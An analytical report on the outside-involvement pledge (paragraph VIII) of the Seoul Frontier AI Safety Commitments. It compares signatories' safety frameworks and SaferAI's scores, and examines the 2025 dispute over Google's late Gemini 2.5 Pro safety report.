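# Outside Involvement in AI Risk Assessment under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

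## What the Seoul pledge on outside involvement asks for

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are eight voluntary promises by developers of advanced artificial intelligence about how they will handle severe risks from their models. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted together. In the last promise, paragraph VIII, each company agrees to explain what part, if any, people outside the company play in assessing its models' risks and in checking the safety rules it has set itself.

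The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release that announced the commitments, dates the summit to 21 and 22 May 2024. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, wrongly placed it in February 2024, perhaps confusing it with the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025. Every signatory promised to publish the main deliverable, a safety framework, by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models.

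The UK government added four signatories to its official web page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), three days before the Paris meeting opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, listed the four names. That brought the total to twenty signatories. METR, a research non-profit that studies the safety of frontier models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025.

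| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Nvidia, Magic |
| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

Several paragraphs give a special role to a company's "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. This is the US government for eleven of the twenty companies. The UK government is the home government of none of them, unless Google DeepMind is counted separately from its American parent. So although the UK hosted the first summit and its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, the text gives it no special standing toward the companies whose models it tests.

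### The terms

The scope of the commitments depends on the meaning of "frontier". The Seoul text defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that can do many kinds of task and that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Read strictly, this covers very few models, because it excludes any that are slightly behind the leaders, and the threshold rises whenever a competitor releases something better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under the Seoul commitments, each developer applies the definition to its own products. In 2025, for example, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", as Nolan reported.

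*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or likely effects. A fixed exam in virology is one example. Red-teaming is more adversarial, with a dedicated person or team looking for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model, often by searching for inputs that make it misbehave. A specialist might, for instance, spend two weeks trying to talk the model past its refusals. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines both terms in nearly the same way, so the usage seems fairly settled. Brundage and colleagues add a term that the Seoul text lacks, verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. The claim might be a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training, and an outsider who is good at evaluation may have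 no means of verifying it or any other claim.

Pre-deployment access is access to a model before its public release. Outsiders want it because what they find can still change the release. Developers have been slow to give it. Four of them had agreed at Bletchley to allow this kind of testing, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK institute the access they had promised. The companies signed the Seoul text a few weeks later.

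Developers disclose most of what they say publicly about these matters in two kinds of document, safety frameworks and model reports. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy. Bengio and colleagues describe the typical framework as a set of if-then commitments, under which the developer will take stated measures if a model reaches a stated threshold. For example, the Anthropic framework that METR examined requires stronger safeguards for a model that can significantly help people with only basic technical training with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model report, which developers usually call a model card or system card, accompanies a particular model and describes its tests and risks. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because its model report for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late and lacked detail. Google rejected the accusation.

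### Reading paragraph VIII

The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents. In paragraph VIII, each signatory commits to "explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of its models, the adequacy of its safety framework, and its adherence to that framework. The paragraph lists governments, civil society, academics and the public as examples, but the words "such as" leave the list open, so a hired testing firm counts too. The paragraph does not require external actors to be independent of the signatory in any sense beyond being outside it.

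Each of the three objects requires different work to assess. Assessing a model's risks requires access to the model. Assessing a framework's adequacy requires the document and enough expertise to judge whether its thresholds are in the right place. Anyone can at least begin that work if the framework is published. Adherence is the hardest to check from outside, since the evidence is in internal records of which tests the company ran, when it ran them and who signed off the result. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) deals only with adherence and leaves adequacy to separate research. This division is sensible because a developer can fully comply with a lax framework or ignore a strict one. An outsider who tests a model and finds no dangerous capability still doesn't know whether the framework is adequate or whether the developer follows it.

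The four groups and three objects in paragraph VIII make twelve combinations. A complete answer would cover each one, even if most entries were "none".

Paragraph VIII commits signatories to "explain" any outside involvement, and the words "if at all" allow them to have none. A signatory can therefore keep the commitment by stating that it involves nobody from outside, but it breaks the commitment if it works with a dozen outside assessors and never mentions them.

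There is a reasonable case for drafting the pledge as a duty to disclose. In May 2024 outside testing of frontier models was new, and governments differed in how much of it they could do themselves. A duty to disclose could apply equally to Amazon and to a small start-up. It might also encourage companies to use outside assessors, since they would not want to state publicly that they have none while their rivals list theirs. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI predicted something similar in the UK government's press release, saying the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

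The pledge to explain outside involvement can nudge companies only if people read the explanations and can compare them. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the announcement, complained that people paid almost no attention to what existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them, and that a basically meaningless framework might go unnoticed. The explanations may also be hard to compare, because paragraph VIII sets no form, date or place for them. One signatory might answer in its framework, another in each model report, and a third in a blog post that it later takes down.

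The Seoul commitments place outside involvement under transparency rather than accountability. They group eight paragraphs under three "outcomes", and the paragraph on outside involvement comes under Outcome 3, which is about being "appropriately transparent". Outcome 2 is that companies are accountable for safe development, but its only paragraph, VI, concerns *internal* accountability: roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company.

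### Where the other paragraphs bring outsiders in

If paragraph VIII stood alone, a signatory could lawyer its way to doing nothing. Four other passages go further, each with its own slack.

In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment. Their assessments "should also consider" the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, home governments or other bodies those governments approve. This duty covers only results that exist. It gives no evaluator a right of access to the model, so a company that never grants access will have few external results to consider.

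Paragraph II covers thresholds, the points beyond which a risk becomes intolerable. Companies should define these with input from "trusted actors", including home governments as appropriate. This gives outsiders a say in the most important judgement in any framework, but the text leaves open who decides which actors are trusted, and the natural reading is that the company does. The paragraph also calls only for input, not approval, so a developer could keep its threshold even if the experts it consulted said it was too high.

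Paragraph VII promises public transparency about paragraphs I to VI, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. If a company cannot publish something, it should still share it with trusted actors, including its home government or a body that government appoints, again "as appropriate". The company itself weighs commercial harm against social benefit, and no outside party reviews its judgment. The exception covers only reporting on paragraphs I to VI, so on its face it does not apply to paragraph VIII. A signatory that cited commercial secrecy to avoid saying *whether* outsiders take part would therefore have trouble finding support in the text.

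The preamble contains the firmest promise of actual outside involvement. In it, the companies commit to implement current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats, and to give third parties incentives to find and report vulnerabilities. A signatory with no outside testers would therefore satisfy paragraph VIII but fall short of the preamble. It is hard to say how far short, because the preamble sets no minimum, and hiring one contractor for one week would count as external red-teaming.

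The preamble also lets the companies change their approaches to all eight paragraphs, provided that they publish the change and their reasons. A company that ended an arrangement with an outside assessor would therefore owe the public an update, but it would have no obligation to the assessor.

### What governments took on

In the leaders' Seoul Declaration, published by the UK government, governments recognised the "particular responsibility" of frontier developers and agreed to "note" the commitments, without endorsing them. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it they recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions that could pose severe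 risks. China, home to three of the companies that eventually signed the commitments, was not among the 27.

The ministers spoke of promoting evaluations, which means encouraging them, and claimed no power to order one. The companies' text contains no penalty or complaints procedure and names no one to judge whether a signatory has kept its word. In July 2025, a member of parliament asked the British government how it assessed Google's compliance in the Gemini case. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI was in continuing discussions with the major developers. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reprints the exchange. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the original press release but added that they would "obviously have to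 be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Accountability, and four questions to test for it

In the same press release, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised that the commitments would ensure "transparency and accountability" from the companies. Mark Bovens distinguished these two terms, which people often conflate, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union. His definition of accountability is useful because one can check whether a given arrangement meets it.

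Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An arrangement that lacks any of these may be valuable, but Bovens would not call it accountability. Publishing information is transparency, which a forum needs but which does not by itself create one. Asking outsiders for advice is participation, which informs a decision beforehand and, in his words, lacks "justification, judgement and consequences". On this account, most of what the Seoul text offers outsiders is transparency (paragraphs VII and VIII) or participation (paragraph II).

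Under Bovens's definition, a voluntary pledge can produce accountability, because the obligation may be informal or even self-imposed. Voluntary audits are one of his examples. Consequences need only be possible, and bad publicity can be enough. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman or audit office, for example, typically exposes a failing and leaves it to parliament to apply pressure. Some scholars would require only reporting and debate, but Bovens keeps the possibility of consequences because it separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". His stricter definition seems right for frontier AI, since paragraph VIII lets a signatory provide information without commitment.

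Accountability concerns past conduct, as the *Introduction* to a Cambridge University Press volume on the subject also stresses, but much outside testing takes place before a model's release. A pre-deployment test is at first only an input to the developer's decision. It becomes part of an accountability relationship when somebody can later ask the developer what it did about the result.

Bovens sorts accountability relations into types by asking four questions: who renders account, to whom, about what, and why? Practical questions about the outsider, based on the parts of his definition, are more useful for finding out whether a particular channel of outside involvement amounts to accountability at all: what can the outsider see, who chooses and pays the outsider, what can the outsider publish, and what follows from a bad finding?

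Outsiders need information about a developer's conduct before they can judge it. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and that even privileged testers usually sent prompts to a model and read the replies, without seeing its internals. Such testing can show that a safeguard fails, but not whether the developer followed its own framework.

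Who chooses and pays the assessor affects whether the assessor's judgement is independent. A company that picks its assessor can pick a mild one, or decline to invite a harsh one back. The same survey found that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Payment by the company does not necessarily rule out independence. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work under conflict-of-interest rules that developed in response to failures. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients.

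Publishing findings gets them to people who can act on them. An audit office with no powers of its own is effective because parliament reads its reports. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluations of AI typically run under confidential, custom contracts, and developers can substantially influence when they happen, what they cover and what is published. Some details should stay secret, such as a working method for bypassing a safeguard against biological weapons. It therefore matters a good deal who decides what to leave out, and whether readers can tell that something is missing.

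The last question is about consequences. Outside involvement may lead to a fix, a delayed release, hostile press coverage, a fine, or nothing. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems that developers then repaired before release. But if the developer was free to ignore the finding, the repair shows good will, which can disappear when a competitor is about to launch.

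The four answers will often conflict, so a good answer to one question is weak evidence about the others. The assessors who see the most tend to be those the developer trusts most and holds to the strictest confidentiality, while an academic with an ordinary account can publish everything but sees very little.

### A company that keeps its word

Suppose a signatory, Larkfield, releases a frontier model, and its model report includes a short, accurate section on outside involvement. A security firm red-teamed the model for ten days before release, and two academics commented on the thresholds in Larkfield's framework. No government, civil society group or member of the public helped assess the model, and no outsider assessed whether the framework was adequate or whether Larkfield had followed it.

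Larkfield chose the security firm and paid it. The firm worked through the same chat window that customers use, under a contract that forbids it to publish its results or confirm that it did the job. On the eighth day it found a way to get the model to give detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, and it reported this to Larkfield's safety team. The team judged that the weakness did not take the model over the company's threshold, and Larkfield released the model on schedule.

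Larkfield has explained how outsiders take part, which is all that paragraph VIII requires. It can also say that it considered an external result (paragraph I), took input on its thresholds (paragraph II) and arranged external red-teaming (the preamble). Yet nobody outside the company is in a position to ask why it went ahead. The outside firm is not allowed to speak, and the academics never saw the model. Ministers and customers have read the model report but do not know there was a finding.

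If one term of the contract were changed to let the firm publish a summary of its findings, a journalist or a member of parliament could ask Larkfield the question in public, and its customers could draw their own conclusions from the answer. Larkfield could still decline to answer.

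## What signatories' safety frameworks say about outsiders

A signatory's safety framework is the obvious place to answer paragraph VIII, because two of the three things outsiders might assess are the framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it. Outsiders can assess neither if the company has not published a framework.

Six signatories had not published a frontier safety framework by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists them as 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The gap was partly geographical. Nine of the eleven American signatories were among the twelve that had published, but none of the three Chinese signatories had, nor had Mistral,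 the only signatory from the European Union.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, still listed the same six companies as missing in a text revised in March 2026 or later. Some companies now have more than one framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI followed with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, written to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Neither replaces the company's older voluntary documents. OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

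### What the large developers promise

Of the large developers, Anthropic makes the firmest promises about outsiders. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, a written argument about how much risk its models pose and why it accepts that risk. It will "usually" ask trusted outside experts for feedback on the draft. It promises a full external review, with published findings, only if the report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the risk.

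The research threshold is high. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from the company's board, can declare on its own that a report is too heavily redacted. It can also request a review when the threshold has not been met and the report is not too heavily redacted, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic may already have met the research threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times story from November, reported that the company had activated part of the policy.

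Anthropic promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it complies with the policy's main procedures, but it promises no outside assessment of whether the policy is adequate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Yet in the same document Anthropic recommends that, across the industry, third parties should ultimately decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic argues that no company can follow its industry-wide recommendations alone. That is partly fair, but a company acting alone can still ask an outsider whether its own thresholds are in the right place.

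OpenAI's promises come with more conditions. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company commits to having third parties evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It will also have third parties stress-test its safeguards if it thinks this is warranted and high-quality testing is available. Both commitments use the word "will", but they bind OpenAI to very little because the company decides whether they apply. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews the evidence and advises the leadership, "may opt" to ask independent experts for an opinion. OpenAI is stricter about security, requiring independent audits for models that reach its High capability level. It names no outsider to judge the framework's adequacy or check that staff follow it.

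The remaining ten frameworks are described here as they stood in December 2025. Google DeepMind treats governments mainly as recipients of information. If a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company will "aim to" tell the appropriate authorities, where this would help the development of safe AI. It "may also consider" telling other organisations. Google DeepMind promises to assess the adequacy of its framework and its own adherence to it at least once a year, which almost exactly matches two of the three things paragraph VIII lists for assessment. But it carries out this assessment itself, and its own governance bodies review the result.

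Meta involves external experts in assessing a model's risks "where appropriate". Its examples of their disciplines range from engineering to law. A leadership team then approves the release or asks for more work, and Meta does not promise outsiders a part in that decision.

Microsoft's framework includes "independent internal audit" and board oversight. An internal auditor can be independent of the team that built a model but is still part of the company, so internal audit does not involve external actors. Microsoft says little about outside review beyond noting the value of learning from it.

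Amazon's governance rules assign decisions to its own staff. The team that tests a model reports any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of development, the chief security officer and the lawyers, and senior leaders decide whether to launch. Other parts of the framework give outsiders some role, and Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 50% for involving external auditors and 25% for having third parties run or repeat its capability tests. Amazon also plans to share information about threats with other developers and government agencies.

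xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relies most heavily on the word "may". It may give vetted outside red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of what it publishes. If it learns of an imminent threat of serious harm, it may notify law enforcement. It promises regular reviews of its own adherence, without an independent auditor. The one route to government that does not depend on xAI's discretion runs through its staff, whom it promises to protect if they report imminent threats to public safety to the relevant agencies.

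### The five smaller or more specialised developers

G42, an Emirati company, promises more outside involvement than any of the largest companies. It commits to an annual external review of its framework's adequacy and an annual external audit of its compliance. Its commitment on assessments of its models and safeguards is weaker, since it seeks external advice only "as deemed appropriate". It also promises to engage with government agencies and academic institutions on safety standards, and to give the UAE government more detailed information than it publishes.

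Magic, an American start-up, says that its engineers will test models "potentially in collaboration with external advisers". It commits more firmly to consulting outsiders before raising its thresholds, which it may do if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe. The board must approve any such change, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety. An outside check is sensible here, since a company under commercial pressure is more likely to loosen a threshold than to tighten one.

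Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, refers to outside penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into its systems, and to red-teaming with external parties. It also supports customers who want to run extra tests before launching a product built on its models. These customers have unusual leverage because they can decline to launch. However, they care about whether a product suits their own use, so a bank testing a chatbot is unlikely to check whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

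Neither Naver, the South Korean internet company, nor NVIDIA, the chip maker, gives outsiders a role in its governance rules. Naver leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee. NVIDIA interviews its engineering teams to pick up early warnings that formal tests miss.

| Company | Outsiders and model risks | Outsiders and adequacy | Outsiders and adherence | Force of the wording |
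|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expert feedback; independent reviewers of some risk reports | None promised | Yearly compliance review | "Will" for reviews, "usually" for feedback |
| OpenAI | Third-party testers; expert opinions | None promised | None promised | "Will", if OpenAI sees a need; "may" for opinions |
| Google DeepMind | Governments receive information on serious risks | Own yearly assessment | Own yearly assessment | "Aim to", "may consider" |
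| Meta | External experts | None promised | None promised | "Where appropriate" |
| Microsoft | Slight mention | Own six-monthly discussion | Internal audit | No firm promise |
| Amazon | Some testing by third parties | Own yearly review | Internal reporting | Few details |
| xAI | Red teams and agencies may see unredacted documents | None promised | Own review | "May" |
| G42 | Expert advice | Yearly external review | Yearly external audit | "Will" for reviews, "as deemed appropriate" for advice |
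| Cohere | Red-teamers, penetration testers, customers | None promised | None promised | Describes practice |
| Naver | None promised | None promised | None promised | – |
| NVIDIA | None promised | None promised | None promised | – |
| Magic | Advisers may help with tests | Advisers' input before a threshold rises | Reports to own board | "Potentially" for tests, firm for thresholds |

Only G42 and Magic promise outsiders a role in judging whether the framework itself is adequate, and neither company is a leading developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set the thresholds that matter most for public safety, but none promises to seek an outside opinion on whether those thresholds are right.

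The frameworks are also vague about who the outsiders are. The companies mostly write about "third parties" and "external experts" rather than naming the groups in paragraph VIII. These terms could cover a university laboratory or a contractor whose contract the company has renewed several times. Where governments appear, they tend to receive information rather than assess risks, and the public's role is to read what the companies publish.

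A company that writes "we may work with third parties" has not explained whether or how it does so, so this discretionary wording is a poor answer to a pledge to explain. A statement that nobody outside the company checks adherence would be less flattering but would answer the question better.

Some of this caution seems reasonable, because few organisations can test a frontier model for, say, help with biological weapons, and a company that promised outside testing of every release might find them all busy. OpenAI's phrase "when available and feasible" covers that situation. But the company could keep the exception and still promise to announce each use of it. Readers could then assume that a test took place unless OpenAI announced otherwise. As it stands, they have to wait for each model report to find out.

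### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's study allows a finer comparison because it scores each company's framework on 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues took these from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment and 50% for moderate treatment. Thorough commitments earn more, and discretionary wording earns less than firm wording.

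Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eleven of the criteria concern what outsiders do or what they may publish.

| What the criterion looks for | Highest score | Companies at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders search for unknown risks before release | Amazon, 10% | 11 |
| Outsiders review the company's models of how harm could occur | Anthropic, G42 and xAI, 50% | 5 |
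| The public or regulators give input on how much risk to accept | Google DeepMind, 10% | 11 |
| Outsiders verify that security is sufficient | Anthropic and OpenAI, 25% | 7 |
| Outsiders verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI and G42, 25% | 9 |
| Outsiders vet the methods for testing capabilities | G42 and Magic, 25% | 6 |
| Outsiders run or repeat capability tests | Anthropic, 50% | 5 |
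| Outsiders vet the methods for monitoring safeguards | OpenAI, 50% | 8 |
| Outsiders run or repeat safeguard tests | Anthropic, 50% | 8 |
| The company promises not to interfere with outsiders' findings | Nobody above 0% | 12 |
| The company involves external auditors | G42, 90% | 1 |

Of the 132 scores behind this table, 83 are zeros and only ten reach 50%. NVIDIA scored zero on every criterion, and Naver on all but one. The companies do best on external audit, partly because the criterion is broad. OpenAI, for example, scored 50% on it for audits of its security and stress tests of its safeguards, although it does not promise an audit of whether it follows its framework.

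The zeros on acceptable risk are harder to excuse than most because the companies promised, in paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, to seek outside input on their thresholds. That promise weakens the possible objection that SaferAI holds a young industry to the standards of nuclear power, though Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is aspirational. Eleven of the twelve frameworks contain nothing about consulting the public or regulators on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind got its 10% for drawing on published research and information from industry forums, which falls well short of consulting a government.

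A company's overall score is a poor measure of its openness to outsiders, because external audit counts for only 2.5 percentage points of the total. Fully promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings would add less than 0.2 points, even though the freedom to publish is one of the main things that separate an independent assessor from a consultant. A developer could therefore rank first while keeping a veto over everything its testers write.

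A low score means that the framework contains little or nothing on a subject, but the company may still be doing something about it. SaferAI scored only the frameworks and left out model reports, where companies describe completed tests. A company can also do less than its framework promises. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model report. Stelling and colleagues concede that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company with thin paperwork from a careless one with good paperwork.

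High scores also call for some caution. The study checks whether a promise exists and cannot judge its quality, so a company that hired an incompetent or friendly auditor would keep its marks. In G42's case, SaferAI helped write the framework that it then scored. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and G42's wording on audits does appear to justify a high mark. They also suggest that companies behind the frontier may make strong promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

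### How the wording has changed

xAI's wording on outsiders became weaker between the draft framework it published in February 2025 and the final version of that August. In the draft, xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. In August it offered only the possibility of showing them unredacted documents. The red teams, formerly "qualified", now had to be "vetted and qualified". A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately of certain threats became a statement that xAI "may" do so. Companies are entitled to revise a draft, and xAI's internal practice may not have changed at all. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the revisions, so a reader cannot tell whether xAI learned something or simply wanted more room.

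In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for coordinating "third-party auditing" with another internal team. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises independent audits only for security, and refers to third-party evaluation and stress testing for capabilities and safeguards. A stress test can show that a safeguard fails, but an audit could also establish whether OpenAI accurately reported the failure to the people who approved the release.

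Anthropic's wording has become stronger in some places and weaker in others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that SaferAI scored, promised to seek input from external experts while developing and conducting assessments of capabilities and safeguards. That has become a softer promise to "usually" seek feedback on a draft risk report. The 2025 version also committed Anthropic to notify a relevant part of the US government if a model needed more than the company's second-level safeguards. The July 2026 policy contains no such commitment, though a duty to notify may survive in the separate documents where Anthropic handles legal requirements.

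In exchange, Anthropic added external review of its risk reports when it completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained the reasons at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and wrote that he was excited about "the move toward external review". Two months later, Anthropic (2026) strengthened the arrangement by giving the trust the power to request reviews and approve reviewers.

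The new policy also partly addresses the criterion on which all twelve companies scored zero. Anthropic's external reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. In the policy, Anthropic gives this assurance only to reviewers of risk reports, not to outside firms that test the models.

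## What developers disclose about outside testing of each model

Readers depend on a model's report to learn who tested it. In March 2025, Google released a leading model without a report, and five months later a group of British politicians accused the company of breaking paragraph VIII. Their complaint is a useful test of what the paragraph requires in practice.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

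Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety tests. Google could hardly argue that the model fell outside the Seoul definition of a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because it was advertising that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

Google explained that this was only an "experimental" release. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google wanted to offer the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. Doshi said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model report when it launched the finished product. But TIME later noted that a few days before Doshi spoke, Google had already given every free user access, which meant hundreds of millions of people.

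Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote on 9 April that Google had not answered their questions about whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. The silence was notable because Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models. A spokesperson sent again a statement from a week earlier, which described tests that Google had run before release and said that a model report was "forthcoming".

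Google published the report on 16 April, 22 days after the release, along with a "preview" version of the model. The report had only a brief section on safety tests. It did not mention outside testing, according to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. It referred to "third-party external testers" but did not name them. Google published further technical reports up to June, including *Gemini 2.5* (2025), but PauseAI found that none of them named the testers or stated whether governments had taken part.

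On 29 August PauseAI UK, the group's British branch, published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Sixty parliamentarians had signed it, including some from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the number later rose to 63. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish a timetable for future safety reports. They also asked it to state, for every release, which government agencies and independent third parties were testing the model and exactly when.

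Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. A spokesperson told TIME that UK AISI and other outsiders took part in the "rigorous safety checks" on its models, including Gemini 2.5. The company named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other outsiders. It also disclosed that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with UK AISI only after the model's release on 25 March.

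### The charge, clause by clause

The parliamentarians relied on three passages of the Seoul text, which correspond to paragraphs I, VII and VIII. Their case is much stronger on paragraph VIII than on paragraph I.

They wrote that Google had committed to conducting safety tests before deployment with input from independent evaluators, as appropriate. This combines two sentences of paragraph I. In AGORA's copy of the text, one is a promise to assess risks before deployment, and the other is a looser promise to consider any outside results that exist. Google says that it tested the model before release, and the letter contains no evidence that it didn't. PauseAI was more careful in its timeline and accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I. But the facts it cited, that the first report came late and omitted outside testing, both concern publication, which falls under paragraph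 VII.

In the preamble the companies also promise to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly. Sceptics of the letter have correctly pointed out that the wording does not require a report on the day of release, since neither passage contains a deadline. There must be some limit, though, or a company could wait until everyone had stopped using a model and still claim to have kept its promise. A delay of 22 days for a thin report and 34 for a fuller one is poor practice, but calling it a clear breach would be an exaggeration.

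Google had made a more specific promise at the White House in July 2023. According to Nolan and Kahn, it agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports were to cover dangerous capabilities and the results of adversarial testing.

The charge that Google breached paragraph VIII is the best supported, at least for April 2025. Google could have complied simply by saying that no government had tested the model, but it left direct questions unanswered. The 28 April update showed that some outsiders had taken part, but it only mentioned external testers and explained almost nothing about how they were involved. PauseAI called the silence about governments an explicit violation.

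Google could argue, though it does not seem to have done so, that the parliamentarians' demand for names and dates at every release goes beyond anything it signed. Paragraph VIII commits companies to explaining how outsiders are involved in "the process" of assessing their models and does not mention individual releases, so a general description of a company's usual practice might be enough.

This reading is plausible, but Google's August statement shows a problem with it. The spokesperson described UK AISI's checks on models including Gemini 2.5 as part of Google's "development process". Readers would take this to mean that the institute tested Gemini 2.5 before its release. The institute received the model only after the public did, so this general account explains little and misleads readers about Google's most capable model.

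By the end of August Google had named four testers, which answered much of the complaint, but it did so through a magazine, five months after the release and in response to a public accusation. Its reported answers still did not cover the American institute, even though Google is an American company. Nobody in the dispute asked about the rest of paragraph VIII, namely who had checked whether Google's framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it. The letter, the timeline and the press coverage dealt only with outsiders' part in assessing risks.

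### Late access and poor explanation

Paragraph VIII does not require developers to give outside testers access before release. Google could have given UK AISI the model a month after release and still kept this commitment in full, provided its report clearly said so.

Some of the letter's defenders thought it had missed the bigger scandal. They considered UK AISI's late access to the model worse than the late report, because testing models before release is a large part of the institute's purpose. This criticism of Google is reasonable and fits most naturally under paragraph I, though the words "as appropriate" give the company plenty of discretion. Some went further and assumed that if UK AISI had no early access, no other outsider did either. That may be true, and it fits Google's April statement, which described only internal tests. But Google did not say when Apollo Research, Dreadnode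 and Vaultis received the model, and a spokesperson avoiding questions about outsiders might well leave them out.

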